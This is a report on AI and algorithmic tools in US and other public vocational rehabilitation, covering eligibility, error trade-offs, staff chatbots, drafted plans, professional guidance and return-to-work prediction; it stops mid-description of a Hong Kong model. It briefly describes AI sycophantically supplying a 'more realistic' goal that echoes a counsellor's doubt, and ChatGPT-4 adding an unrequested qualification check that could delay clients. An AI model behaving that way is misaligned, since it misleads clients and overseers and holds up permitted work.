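# Algorithmic assessment and service planning in public vocational rehabilitation: benefits, errors and human review

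## How public vocational rehabilitation decides, and where algorithms enter

Public vocational rehabilitation is a set of publicly funded services that help people with disabilities or lasting illness prepare for, find, keep or return to work. Its staff decide who qualifies, who is served first when money runs short, and what each person gets. Software has begun to inform these decisions, from chat assistants for staff to formulas that set a budget without human review. Research on such software inside vocational rehabilitation is scarce. Much of the evidence comes from general employment services, which are open to all job seekers, and disability services, which pay for support in daily life.

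In the United States, state agencies run the programme, mostly with federal money. The U.S. Department of Education's *FY 2027 Budget Summary* reports that they serve nearly one million people a year and that nearly 120,000 clients entered competitive integrated employment in 2025, meaning ordinary jobs at ordinary pay alongside people without disabilities. Of these clients, 95% had disabilities that count as significant or most significant under the programme's rules. The 2017 figure was about 168,000, based on OMB's *Rehabilitation Services Vocational Rehabilitation Grants to States*, a programme page from the White House budget office, which lists 173,378 employment outcomes for that year, 97% of them competitive and integrated. The reporting years may not match exactly, but that could hardly explain so large a drop.

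The federal grant for 2026 was $4,247.4 million after an automatic cut of 5.7%, and states pay roughly a fifth of the total cost. Pennsylvania's agency alone works with more than 76,000 students and adults a year, and 6,409 of its clients found jobs in programme year 2024, according to the Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry's *L&I Services See 13 Percent Increase in Rate of Employment*. The larger figure includes thousands of school students who are not yet looking for permanent work, so dividing one by the other does not give a success rate.

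The Department of Education has long administered the federal grants for vocational rehabilitation through its Rehabilitation Services Administration, but this is changing. On 16 June 2026 the department announced an agreement under which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) will handle grants under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, the law behind the programme, while Education keeps "all statutory responsibilities", according to Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Strikes Deal To Offload Special Education* (2026). Lieberman's *Education Department Moves Special Ed. and Civil Rights to Other Agencies* (2026) reports that the Rehabilitation Services Administration is to move to HHS's Administration on Disabilities. The departments probably split the work this way for legal reasons. NPR's *Trump further guts Education Dept. by shifting oversight of special ed* (2026) attributes a similar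 split for special education grants to laws that seem to require Education to keep oversight.

### One client, from application to closure

Ruth, an invented client, is a 46-year-old hospital cook who can no longer work ten-hour shifts on her feet because of multiple sclerosis. She has heard that the state has an agency for people in her position.

A person decides for herself whether to apply, and an error at this stage is easy to overlook. If a website or a clerk wrongly tells her that the programme is only for people who have never worked, and she doesn't apply, the agency has no file on her and no way to notice the mistake.

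If Ruth applies, the U.S. Code's *Eligibility and individualized plan for employment* gives the agency 60 days to decide whether she is eligible. The agency can take longer if both sides agree to more time in exceptional circumstances, or if it is still trying her out in real work. In practice, a counsellor decides whether Ruth has a qualifying disability and whether she needs vocational rehabilitation to get, keep or regain work that suits her. The counsellor starts with existing information, such as medical files, Social Security data and what Ruth and her family report, and arranges new assessments only where that information is insufficient. If Ruth already drew Social Security disability benefits, the agency would have to presume her eligible.

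An applicant who is wrongly refused loses access to every service in the programme. Because the counsellor works largely from existing records, one missing letter from a neurologist could cause a wrong refusal. National data have been a poor guide to how often this happens. In 2023 the national case record held the date of each eligibility decision but not its result, according to the Rehabilitation Services Administration's *Supporting Statement Part A* (2023), which proposed adding the result. Even a full count of refusals would not show how many were wrong.

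Eligibility does not guarantee service. A state agency that cannot serve everyone must follow an order of selection, which puts people with the most significant disabilities first. Ruth's counsellor places her in a priority category according to how severely her illness limits her and how much service she will need. Multiple sclerosis is worse in some months than in others, so if she is assessed in a good month, she may be placed in too low a category and have to wait. Indiana's agency started a waiting list in August 2017 and did not have every category open again until October 2024, according to the Indiana Commission on Rehabilitation Services' *Indiana CRS 2024 Annual Report*. Few people may have waited all seven years, but in even one year someone in Ruth's position can use up her savings and lose the employer who might have found her a different post.

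When Ruth's turn comes, she and the counsellor work out an Individualized Plan for Employment, which names her job goal and the services to reach it. Federal law allows 90 days for this after a client is found eligible. For clients who were on a waiting list, Maryland's Division of Rehabilitation Services (DORS) starts the 90 days when they leave it, according to its staff manual, *RSM 2, Section 600* (2025). A supervisor can approve extending the period to 180 days. Before choosing a goal, a Maryland client can visit employers, shadow a worker, try out a job or take formal tests. Ruth chooses purchasing and menu planning for a hospital, desk work that draws on what she knows. Her plan lists a course in purchasing software and advice on managing fatigue at work, with the provider of each, a timetable and a way to measure progress.

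Both Ruth and a qualified counsellor on the agency's staff must sign the plan, so neither side can impose it. In Maryland, the counsellor signs last, and a supervisor must also approve the plan unless the counsellor has delegated authority. Ruth may write the draft herself, alone or with people she trusts, and bring it to the counsellor. She and the counsellor must review the plan at least once a year and can amend it if both sign again. They can correct mistakes this way, but Ruth will not recover the lost time. She may spend months training for a job that she cannot do for long if the goal is badly chosen, or be hired and then lose the job if the plan omits the advice on fatigue.

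The agency then provides services such as counselling, training, treatment, job placement and sometimes help after hiring. The counsellor monitors progress and can propose changes. If the agency cuts or stops a service, it must tell Ruth in writing how to contest that. The counsellor eventually closes the case, and it counts as a success if Ruth has kept a suitable job for at least 90 days. Many cases close with no job, and some close before any service has begun. Among people with intellectual disabilities who left the programme in the year to June 2023, 83% had received services, according to the Institute for Community Inclusion's *Vocational Rehabilitation Services and Outcomes of People with Intellectual Disabilities*. The remaining 17% is not an error rate, because some of those people will have moved away or changed their minds. If Ruth's case is closed too soon, she could relapse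 in the fifth month of her new job and have no counsellor to call, unless her plan provided for help after hiring.

### How general employment services differ

Unlike vocational rehabilitation, general employment services (job centres in most countries) serve unemployed people of every kind. Many must register to draw a benefit and then show that they are looking for work. A caseworker there often has a larger caseload than a rehabilitation counsellor and less time for each person. A job seeker who misses an appointment can lose income, whereas Ruth's plan has no force until she signs it.

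Many disabled people nonetheless use these services. Some have never heard of vocational rehabilitation or do not qualify for it, and others fall ill while unemployed. In Norway and Sweden, one public agency runs both ordinary job placement and vocational rehabilitation. Findings from job centres are therefore relevant to disabled clients, but a tool that performs well across all job seekers may do worse for the minority whose health is the main obstacle to work, especially if its data contain little about health.

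### Five kinds of tool

Software can enter Ruth's path at several points, with very different power over the result.

Ruth may start by asking a question-answering assistant, today usually a chatbot built on a language model, whether she qualifies. The counsellor may also ask it which services the manual allows. The assistant makes no decisions, but a wrong answer can still keep Ruth from applying or lead the counsellor to turn down a request that the rules permit.

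Text-drafting software turns an interview or case file into a case note, eligibility summary or draft plan, which staff then correct and sign. Omissions are a more likely danger than false statements, because a counsellor can spot a false sentence while reading but may not notice that a draft leaves out a client's fatigue.

Outcome prediction estimates the probability of a particular result, such as a client being back at work within a year. A statistical model calculates this probability from the records of earlier clients, and the counsellor might look at it during assessment or when choosing services.

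Profiling uses such a score or forecast to sort people into groups that receive different help. In Ruth's case, it would most naturally be used to assign her priority category. That would raise a legal problem, because the order of selection depends on the severity of a disability, and a forecast that Ruth will probably find work anyway is no ground for moving her down the list. Job centres have more freedom to use such forecasts, and most of the known profiling systems are theirs.

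An automated decision takes effect before a staff member has looked at it. For example, software may suspend a payment after a missed appointment, or a formula may set the yearly budget for someone's care. The main examples come from Australia's benefit system and Idaho's disability services.

The same program can belong to more than one of these kinds, depending on how an agency uses it. A score is advice when a counsellor consults it, but it becomes a decision when it automatically triggers a refusal letter.

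The case for all five is that they could reduce paperwork, bring help earlier and make decisions more consistent. Indiana's agency had 22% more applicants in 2024 than two years before, and federal law still gave it 60 days for each. A drafted note saves time only if checking it takes less time than writing it. The main attraction of prediction is earlier help. A forecast in Ruth's first week could bring her services before she has been idle for months, but that is also when the agency knows least about her. Two counsellors may read the same file and choose different priority categories, whereas a formula gives the same answer whenever the data are the same, so if it is wrong about relapsing illnesses, the error affects everyone who has one.

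### Errors among 100 clients

The kind of error a tool makes matters more to the people concerned than how often it is wrong. A tool makes an exclusion error when it classifies someone who needs a service as not needing it or not entitled to it, and an inclusion error when it classifies someone who does not need a service as needing it.

A hypothetical job centre has 100 new clients and can give extra help to some of them. Without that help, 30 would still be out of work in a year, and 70 would find a job on their own. The base rate, the share of the whole group for whom the outcome occurs, is 30%. Assuming the help works, these 30 are the people who need it. (A real job centre can't observe these numbers directly, because once it has helped someone, it can't see what would have happened otherwise.) A model scores each client from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a greater risk of staying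 out of work. The job centre then picks a threshold and helps everyone whose score reaches it.

| Score | Clients | Need the help | Do not need it | Exclusion errors if the threshold is the lowest score in this row | Inclusion errors at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| 50–74 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 9 | 24 |
| 25–49 | 25 | 6 | 19 | 3 | 43 |
| 0–24 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 0 | 70 |

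With the threshold at 50, the agency helps the 45 clients in the top two rows. Of these, 21 need the help and the other 24 are inclusion errors. The nine people in need who scored below 50 get no help and are the exclusion errors. Raising the threshold to 75 cuts the inclusion errors to eight but doubles the exclusion errors to 18. Lowering it to 25 leaves only three people in need without help but gives 43 places to people who would have managed alone. The best threshold depends on how bad it is to waste a place compared with leaving Ruth out of work for a year, which statistics cannot settle. In practice, the budget often determines the choice.

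Overall accuracy does not show how this choice affects people in need. The tool correctly classifies 74 of the 100 clients at a threshold of 75 and only 67 at a threshold of 50, but at 50 it misses half as many people in need. Classifying everyone as not needing help would be correct for 70 clients and miss all 30 who need it.

Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen person who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairing each of the 30 clients in the table who need help with each of the 70 who do not gives 2,100 pairs. The client in need has the higher score in 1,537.5 of them, counting each pair from the same row as half, so the AUC is about 0.73. The AUC measures how well the model ranks people. Because it is the same for every threshold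 in the table, it does not show whether an agency left three people in need without help or 18.

The base rate also matters. If the same model is used in a town where only 10 clients in 100 need the help, and it detects the same share of those who do, a threshold of 50 selects seven of the ten and about 31 of the other 90. The AUC is unchanged, but fewer than one in five of the people selected need the help, compared with nearly half in the first group.

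The term "false positive" can mislead readers of the research literature because its meaning depends on what a model predicts. If a model predicts that a person will stay unemployed, a false positive is someone marked as at risk who then finds a job. This is an inclusion error if the mark brings help. If a model predicts that a person will find work, a false positive is someone predicted to find work who does not. This is an exclusion error if the agency withholds help on the basis of that prediction. Two papers can therefore report the same false positive rate but describe opposite harms. From here on, this report uses "inclusion error" and "exclusion error" instead, because their meanings do not depend on which outcome a model predicts.

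### Review and appeal

Agencies that adopt such tools commonly promise that a human will stay involved. This promise can refer to either of two safeguards, which catch different mistakes.

In human review, a staff member examines the tool's output before a decision takes effect and has the power to change it. A decision that departs from the output is an override. Ruth's counsellor, for example, reviews a drafted plan by checking it against her file and restoring the advice on fatigue. In Maryland, a supervisor then provides a second review. All of this can happen without Ruth's knowledge. A hurried counsellor may accept the output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. Even careful review cannot correct for information missing from the file.

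If Ruth appeals a decision, somebody who did not make it hears her case. In US vocational rehabilitation, she can request mediation, a hearing before an impartial officer who can order the agency to act, or both. She can bring facts that no reviewer had, such as what a bad month looks like. But she has to know that a decision was made, understand the reason for it and have the strength to contest it. Each state has a client assistance programme that advises people in these disputes. The administration's 2027 budget request includes no separate money for these programmes, but would let states pay for them from their main grant.

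Appeals also rarely correct inclusion errors, because a client who receives a service without needing it has no reason to complain. Exclusion errors reach a hearing only when the person knows about them, and someone who didn't apply because of a chatbot's answers has no decision to appeal. A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that a tool makes few mistakes.

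## AI assistants and drafted plans in US vocational rehabilitation

Most of the AI tools that US vocational rehabilitation agencies have publicised are for looking up rules, exchanging messages with clients and drafting text. None of these tools makes formal decisions about clients, but their mistakes can still affect those decisions.

### Looking up the rules in Washington State

Washington's Division of Vocational Rehabilitation (DVR), part of the state's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS), introduced a chatbot for its staff, the DVR AI Knowledge Interpreter, in November 2023. According to DSHS (2023), it draws on a customer manual of more than 600 pages and on state and federal laws, policies and contracts. It answers questions in plain language, with links to the supporting passages, and can also present the answer as a story. Its database is closed, meaning it holds only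 official material.

When DSHS announced the tool, it gave no figures on accuracy or time saved and described no check on answers before users read them. Users therefore have to check the answers themselves by opening the links.

A closed database keeps out unreliable web pages, but a chatbot can still misread a correct passage or miss a relevant one. Links to the source passages help users catch misreadings more than omissions. Suppose a Maryland counsellor asks a similar tool how long she has to agree a plan with a client who has just left the waiting list. The tool might answer 90 days from the eligibility decision, and link to a genuine passage that gives this general rule but doesn't mention that Maryland starts the period later for clients from the waiting list. If she trusts the link, she will think the deadline passed long ago and may rush the plan.

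Experienced staff catch some of these errors. In Manager Minute (2026), a podcast from the Vocational Rehabilitation Technical Assistance Center, host Carol Pankow said she found AI summaries of policies and procedures very helpful, except that the software sometimes inserted an unrelated passage. She noticed because she works with such documents all the time. In another episode, Massachusetts staff explained that the state had adopted a similar policy assistant partly because its experienced counsellors are retiring and newer ones need to find information quickly. Those newer counsellors are less likely to notice when the tool is wrong.

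An agency could measure the problem cheaply by having policy specialists answer a few hundred real questions from counsellors and compare their answers with the chatbot's. The specialists should count chatbot answers that would lead to exclusion errors separately from those that would lead to inclusion errors.

### Messages and appointments in Texas and the veterans' programme

In June 2023, Texas added an automated assistant called SARA (Semi-Autonomous Research Assistant) to ReHabWorks, its case management system for vocational rehabilitation. According to *ReHabWorks and Wins in Texas*, an entry by the Texas Workforce Commission for a government technology award, clients and staff use SARA to communicate by text and email. SARA books appointments when the counsellor is free, sends reminders, collects documents, and asks clients how their job search or course is going. It also records each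 exchange in the case file, so the counsellor doesn't have to type it up.

Reminders and follow-up messages go out automatically, so a counsellor can correct a mistaken one only after it has been sent. Most such mistakes would be minor. It would be more serious if the system recorded a client's message but nobody read it, for example if Ruth wrote that her new medication was making the course impossible.

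The Department of Veterans Affairs uses the same product in Veteran Readiness and Employment, its separate programme for veterans with service-related disabilities. The department's *VR&E Electronic Virtual Assistant (e-VA powered by SARA)* (2020) introduced it to staff as a way to spend less time on routine case management. In GovCIO Media & Research's *This Virtual Assistant Uses AI to Improve Case Management at VA*, the programme's head, Nick Pamperin, said that adoption was 96% and that e-VA had scheduled 360,000 appointments automatically. These figures measure use of the tool, but not how many hours it saves counsellors or whether more veterans attend their appointments.

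Pamperin also said that the software examines the tone and content of emails to direct veterans to the service they need. This carries more risk than booking an appointment. A veteran with a brain injury may write a short, angry email about a late payment when the real problem is that he can't follow his course. If the software sends him to the payments team, he could wait weeks for the wrong kind of help. Pamperin gave no figure for how often the software picks the wrong service.

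The programme can also write to many veterans at once. It once told 10,000 veterans it listed as ready for work about three employers looking for ten skills. A veteran whose record wrongly showed him as still in training would not have received the message or had any way of knowing he had missed it.

SARA's maker, SARAWorks, is a partner of the national centre that advises state agencies, according to the page for the centre's podcast, Manager Minute. The company's director of operations and a coordinator from Alaska's agency, an early customer, praised SARA on Manager Minute (2023). Their praise may well be justified, but it is not an independent evaluation.

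### The paperwork burden and the promised savings

Counsellors have good reason to want help with paperwork. In *Smarter Data, Better Outcomes*, Clayton-Johnson, Leonard and Manzanales, three managers at state agencies, describe how the federal case report has grown. It once had about 150 data elements for each participant and was due once a year, after the case had closed. It now has more than 300, and agencies must send it every quarter for every applicant, every participant and everyone whose case closed in the past six quarters. Staff must also validate at least 25 of these elements for each case, many of which require documents from the client.

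Clayton-Johnson and colleagues write that some agencies have moved money and full-time posts from counselling to data work. They want the government to drop 71 of the form's elements. They have a stake in lighter reporting and do not measure the hours it takes, but the form has clearly grown. Deadlines add to the pressure. In March 2024, 31 of the 78 state agencies were under corrective action plans for problems that included late eligibility decisions and service plans, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Impacts on Employment for People with Disabilities* (Cordero, Cho and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from Washington's separate agency for blind people.

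Language models can help a counsellor write a case note faster, but she still has to enter hundreds of data elements and obtain the required documents. Software can reduce that work only by reusing information the agency already has, which depends more on how its databases are connected than on AI.

The Texas Workforce Commission expected an easier interface to save the 1,753 users of its system 5% of their working time, worth about $4.4 million a year. It expected to save another 1% by replacing overnight updates with immediate ones. These forecasts covered the whole $6 million renovation, of which SARA was one part.

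The commission also expected to save half an hour on each of 950 purchase orders and 1,200 payment vouchers a day, because staff would no longer enter the same data twice. It valued this saving at $439,460 a year. At its own rate of $10.22 per document, that amount covers only 20 working days, so either the daily numbers or the yearly total must be wrong.

The commission later reported results mostly about the cost of the software. Its yearly server bill fell by about 9%, from $182,586 to $166,804. It gave no measured saving in staff time. In GovTech's *TWC Modernizes Vocational Rehab Case Management System*, a spokesperson mentioned feedback from staff about time saved but gave no figures. The commission also reported that vocational rehabilitation engaged 1,963 more clients between April 2023 and April 2024 than in the year before, but this period began before SARA joined the system, and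 the number of clients can rise for many reasons.

Three years later, Jeanette Lee, a former counsellor who had also managed information technology in the private sector, described a different experience to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews state agencies. Lee (2026) reports that counsellors may still have to retype clients' personal details, providers and services when they request a service or prepare a document. She also describes searching for documents in more than one system and tracking legal deadlines outside the case management system. Clients who have recently lost their sight may need a counsellor's help just to send in a document.

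Lee describes only her own work, and she gives no hours either. Her account still matters because it contradicts the forecast of less duplicate entry. She also writes that counsellors wait overnight for reports on their caseloads, although the commission had promised immediate updates. These could both be true if records update immediately but the reports drawn from them do not. A simple time study before and after the renovation would have answered most of these questions. Lee recommends that the state order an independent assessment now.

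### Prompts that turn client details into assessments

Some counsellors build their own tools rather than wait for their agency to buy software. Stephanie Nelson, a vocational rehabilitation counsellor in Virginia, runs VocRehabTools, a free website with tools for colleagues and job seekers. She explains in *About the Developer* that she built it to fill a gap she saw in her own work.

VocRehabTools' *Job Goal Alignment Checker* produces a prompt, or written instructions for a language model. The counsellor enters details about a client, chooses some options and copies the prompt into ChatGPT or another AI tool. That AI tool then assesses whether the job goal suits the client's strengths, interests and disabilities and the local labour market, and lists likely barriers and next steps. Because the counsellor chooses the AI tool, two colleagues could enter the same details and get different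 assessments.

Nelson warns users that the output can contain errors or gaps and that they must verify every recommendation. The page has no test results showing which errors are common. According to VocRehabTools' *Vocational Rehabilitation, Disability Employment, and Assessment Tools*, the site also offers a Progress Measure Generator, a Voice Casenote Editor and a Vocational Assessment Tool. The assessment tool gathers basic information on a client's strengths, interests, limitations and goals. Nelson says in *Free Online Career Assessment for Vocational Rehabilitation Professionals and People with Disabilities* that it does not replace a full vocational evaluation.

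Privacy is a further difficulty. In VocRehabTools' *CRCC AI Guidelines* (2026), Nelson writes that she designed the site with no login, no storage and no input of client data. Yet the Job Goal Alignment Checker includes the instruction "Fill in client details". She presumably means that users should leave out identifying details. The main risk arises when the counsellor pastes the prompt into an outside program. "A 46-year-old hospital cook with multiple sclerosis", plus the name of a small town, could identify Ruth without her name. Removing her occupation would protect her better, but the assessment would then leave out her experience in hospital kitchens, which is the main reason her goal makes sense.

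A model may also judge disabled people unfairly. Cordero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues, which found that AI ranked résumés mentioning disability-related honours or credentials below otherwise identical ones. That study was about hiring, but a counsellor who mentions Ruth's multiple sclerosis when asking a model whether her goal is realistic could encounter the same bias. The model's assessment might then steer Ruth towards easier or lower-paid work, with reasons that sound sensible.

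### The evidence behind federal encouragement

On 18 October 2024 the Rehabilitation Services Administration (2024) wrote to state agencies to encourage responsible use of AI. It suggested preparing clients for careers in AI, using AI to support them in any job, and using it to make the programme more efficient. On efficiency, it pointed to Washington's chatbot. It also quoted a claim that is the most important part of the letter for an agency considering a drafting tool: that AI algorithms "have been shown to enhance assessment and planning" and so lead to better service plans.

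The quotation comes from Skerritt and Wolstein's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Case Management and Job Development Practices* (2023), which they describe as a systematic review and meta-analysis. A systematic review uses fixed rules to search for all the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results statistically. Readers would normally expect such an article to give the number of studies, the number of participants and the size of the effects.

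Skerritt and Wolstein report none of this. They write that the next section will give effect sizes and confidence intervals, but it is a general discussion without any numbers. They also acknowledge that few studies have examined AI in this field. Their inclusion criteria allowed only studies that involved people with disabilities and reported results in rehabilitation counselling, yet many of their main findings rest on works about other subjects. For example, they cite Frey and Osborne's article on how susceptible jobs are to computerisation to support the claim that AI helps job coaches give personal support and so improves job retention.

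The only source cited for the sentence that the federal administration quoted is Davenport and Kalakota's *The potential for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2019), a five-page article in *Future Healthcare Journal*. The article isn't about vocational rehabilitation, and it appeared three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so it can't have tested the chatbots that counsellors use today. The administration nevertheless used the quoted sentence as evidence that AI improves service plans for disabled clients. AI may well improve them, but the letter gives no good reason to believe that it already has.

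The letter also carries less weight than it did. It relied heavily on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not automatically withdraw the letter, but it is unclear whether officials still stand by it. This changes little for the states in practice, because the letter encouraged them to use AI but did not require it. In a disclaimer at the end, the Department of Education also says that it does not guarantee the accuracy of outside material or endorse it. With the programme's grants now moving to another department, an agency would be unwise to cite the letter as proof that a product works.

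### A test on six ethics questions

Few studies have directly tested language models on rehabilitation counselling. *Navigating the Ethical Frontier* (Skerrit and Bourgeois, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4's answers to six questions with those of the ethics committee of the Commission on Rehabilitation Counselor Certification (CRCC). The questions came from two of the committee's advisory opinions, issued in 2019 and 2020. ChatGPT-4 answered each question once without CRCC's ethics code and once with the full code attached.

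ChatGPT-4's answers mostly agreed with the committee's, with or without the code. All said that a counsellor may recommend a training course and then ask the provider how the client is getting on, provided the client gives informed consent. They also agreed that a certified counsellor may give vocational tests if she is competent to use them. When ChatGPT-4 had the code, it cited specific standards, but its conclusions changed little.

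The committee and ChatGPT-4 differed in two notable ways. The committee regarded a certified counsellor as qualified to receive raw test data, whereas ChatGPT-4 recommended checking her qualifications first. This extra check could make a client wait longer for help. The committee also treated the release of copyrighted tests as a legal question and advised consulting a lawyer, while ChatGPT-4 treated it as both legal and ethical and recommended asking the publisher for permission.

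Skerrit and Bourgeois conclude that AI can support ethical decisions but should not replace human judgement. Their study is too small to show how reliable AI would be even in that supporting role. They compared the answers themselves, without scoring them, and acknowledge that their views could have influenced the comparison. ChatGPT-4 can give different answers to the same question, but they did not measure how much its answers varied. CRCC had issued both opinions before ChatGPT-4 existed, so its training data may have included them. ChatGPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better or make different mistakes.

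The study also did not test plan drafting. An ethics question contains most of the relevant facts in a few lines, but to draft a plan, a model has to find what matters in a long file, including things the client mentioned only once. A good result on ethics questions would therefore not show that a model can be trusted with Ruth's plan.

### A fluent draft with the wrong goal

Suppose Ruth's counsellor asks a language model to draft her Individualized Plan for Employment from the notes of their meeting, a letter from her neurologist and a list of local vacancies. The draft is well written and has no spelling mistakes. It names a provider, a timetable and a measure of progress for each service. This invented example shows how it could still fail her:

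| What the records contain | What the draft contains | What the counsellor must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth wants to work in purchasing and menu planning for a hospital. | Her goal is general office administration, because there are many vacancies nearby. | The goal in the draft with Ruth's own statement of it |
| The neurologist describes fatigue that gets worse during the day. | A software course runs every afternoon, and there is no advice on managing fatigue. | Each limitation in the medical records with the services and timetable |
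| Ruth and the counsellor agreed that she would get help after being hired. | Services end on her first day at work. | The services agreed at the meeting with those in the draft |

Every sentence in the draft could be accurate. There may be many office vacancies, and the course may run in the afternoon. Proofreading would not reveal the problem, so the counsellor has to start with the records and look for each important item in the draft. Citations like those in Washington's chatbot would not help much, since a service missing from the draft has no citation to check.

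The counsellor also needs the original records. If software had also written the meeting notes and left out Ruth's fatigue, the plan would match the notes, and only the neurologist's letter or Ruth herself could reveal the omission. The counsellor should compare an amended plan with the last signed version, in case it omits a service that should continue.

Lee proposes that software assemble a draft plan from confirmed information about the client's intake, eligibility, assessment, choices, goal and services. The counsellor would review the draft, discuss it with the client and authorise the final plan. The software would mark every change and keep every signed version, which would make a changed goal much easier to spot than in a chatbot's free text. But the draft would still omit Ruth's fatigue if the counsellor never entered it as a confirmed fact.

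Comparing a draft with the records also takes up some of the time the tool saves. If writing Ruth's plan takes 60 minutes and proofreading a draft takes 10, the tool appears to save 50 minutes, but if comparing the draft with her records takes another 35, it saves only 15. (These figures are also invented.) If an agency gives counsellors more clients on the assumption that the tool saves 50 minutes per plan, they will have no time for the comparison.

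Skerrit and Bourgeois describe an experiment by Tolmeijer and colleagues in which people worked with AI and human experts on ethical decisions. Participants rated the AI as more capable but the humans as more morally trustworthy, and overall they trusted the AI more. The experiment did not involve rehabilitation plans, but counsellors with similar trust in AI could be reluctant to override a draft that looks competent.

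Ruth has to sign the plan, so she may notice that the goal is not hers. She is less likely to notice that advice on fatigue is missing if nobody has told her the agency could provide it. She might also assume that the counsellor changed the goal for a good reason. She can contest the plan later, but it would be much better for the counsellor to go through it with her before either of them signs. The counsellor could begin by asking Ruth to describe her goal and needs in her own words before showing her the draft.

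### Professional guidance for counsellors

On 5 February 2026, CRCC (2026) announced its first guidance on AI for certified counsellors, written by a task force of its ethics committee. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) and Guiding Statements to support Certified Rehabilitation Counselors* (2026) allows counsellors to use AI for work such as summarising job trends, matching skills to occupations and drafting résumés. It also describes note-taking tools that write a summary from a recording or the counsellor's own notes. Under the guidance, counsellors must keep final authority and remain accountable for every decision.

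A counsellor must not enter client information into a public tool such as ChatGPT unless she can make it anonymous. For client work, she may use only systems that her agency has vetted and that comply with HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information. The vendor must also have signed a contract to protect the data. Pasting Ruth's full file into a free chatbot would clearly break these rules. CRCC is less clear about whether a counsellor may use a public tool with anonymized client information, because it advises counsellors to strip out personal details but also warns them never to use unverified public AI for client work.

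Clients must give informed consent. The counsellor should explain in plain language that she is using AI, what data goes into it and what it will produce. The client can opt out without penalty. The counsellor records the discussion in the case file and raises the matter again if the tool or its use changes significantly.

CRCC also warns that AI can invent job requirements, research or salary figures, repeat biases from its training data, and be sycophantic, agreeing too readily with the user. If Ruth's counsellor privately doubts that a person with multiple sclerosis can manage purchasing for a hospital and asks a chatbot for a "more realistic" goal, the chatbot may simply supply one. Ruth would then face two opinions against her plan that seem independent, although both started with the counsellor's doubt.

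Some of the advice is too general to prevent the omissions in Ruth's draft. CRCC tells counsellors to evaluate AI output against ethical standards, their knowledge of the client and good practice, but doesn't tell them to compare a drafted plan with the client's stated goal, medical records and agreed services. A short list of these comparisons would be more useful to a busy counsellor than another reminder to use judgement.

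The American Board of Vocational Experts, whose members often testify in court, has published *Guidelines for Ethical AI Use in Forensic Vocational Evaluations*. The guidelines allow AI to search for suitable jobs but require an expert to confirm that the jobs are appropriate and exist. The same check would be sensible in public vocational rehabilitation, where a plan based on a job that doesn't exist could waste months of training.

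Recording a meeting may affect what a client says. Robert Froehlich, a former chair of CRCC's ethics committee, told Manager Minute that he is very uncomfortable with software that listens to a counselling session and helps to write the note. He said he probably wouldn't use it even with consent, though he added that this might be generational. If Ruth is embarrassed about her worst days, she might not mention them when she knows that a machine is recording. The summary would then accurately reflect what she said, but her plan would lack a service she needs.

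CRCC's guidance covers only some of the people who write plans, because state agencies also employ counsellors without its certificate. The law does not generally require the certificate for counselling, as Yu, Schiro-Geist and colleagues (2025) note in their study of certified and uncertified counsellors in four states. Uncertified counsellors rely on their agency's own rules for guidance. Even certified counsellors will find a client's right to opt out easier to honour with some tools than with others. If Ruth objects to AI-written notes, her counsellor can write them herself. In Texas, however, the automated assistant is built into the case management system and handles routine communication, so the agency would need to offer clients like Ruth another way to make appointments and send documents.

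## Models that predict return to work: Hong Kong, Virginia and Norway

Drafting tools work from a client's statements and file, while prediction models also estimate how the case will end. Researchers have built these models for injured workers, people with intellectual disabilities and people on sick leave. Most estimate who will probably work, or when. But an agency deciding whom to help usually needs to know who would gain from a service, and which service would help most.

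### Likely to work or likely to gain

Suppose an agency somehow knew each client's chance of being in work in a year, depending on what help she or he received. The clients and figures here are invented:

| Client | No service | Software course | Job coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, an office worker with back pain | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| Ruth, the hospital cook with multiple sclerosis | 40% | 50% | 70% |
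| Paul, a driver with a brain injury | 10% | 12% | 35% |

Anna will probably work whatever the agency does, so a model that predicts outcomes would rank her first. But no service would raise her chance of working by more than four percentage points, whereas a job coach would raise Ruth's by 30 points and Paul's by 25. An agency with one job coach will choose Anna if it wants quick successes, or Paul if it puts the poorest prospects first. Ruth, who would gain most, comes second on either ranking. A software course does almost nothing for Paul, so an agency that had offered him only courses might conclude that nothing could help him.

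The gain from a service is a client's chance of employment with the service minus the chance without it. An agency's records show only what happened after the help each client received. To estimate the gain, researchers therefore have to compare similar people who did and did not receive the service, preferably after assigning it at random.

A service's benefit is easier to estimate for a whole group than for one client. *Predicting the time to get back to work* (Bouliotis, Underwood and Froud, 2024) cites evidence that, for people with severe mental health difficulties, Individual Placement and Support is more than twice as likely to lead to employment as traditional vocational rehabilitation. Individual Placement and Support finds people a job first and then trains them in it. The evidence is a good reason to offer it to the group, but a counsellor can't use it to tell which of two clients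 in the group would gain more.

### Hong Kong: from an injury record to a suggested plan

Smart Work Injury Management (SWIM) forecasts how long an injured worker in Hong Kong will be on sick leave and suggests what the case manager should do. It comes from private case management of work injuries, not from a public vocational rehabilitation agency. Ng, Chen and colleagues built it from 90,154 injury records that one consultancy company had collected since 2000, and they describe it in *Smart Work Injury Management (SWIM) System* (2023). For 15,515 of these cases, the company also had a log of changes, such as revised estimates of sick leave. The team lists a private rehabilitation company among its affiliations, so the paper is not an independent evaluation.

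SWIM works in five steps:

1. It takes in facts about the worker and the accident, including age, salary, industry, the physical demands of the job, the injured body part and the cause. It also uses an "alertness" score, which records whether the case manager thinks the case needs extra attention.
2. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compresses each case into 100 numbers and learns to rebuild the case from them. The numbers work like coordinates on a map, and similar cases end up close together.
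3. A second network estimates where on this map the case will end. In symbols, the encoder E turns the fixed facts C and the days elapsed t into a point z = E(C, t). The predictor P then gives the likely end point P(z), and the decoder D turns this back into days of sick leave.
4. SWIM makes separate forecasts for ordinary cases and for serious ones that need "high-level management". The longer a case runs past the usual time for such an injury, the more likely SWIM is to treat it as serious.
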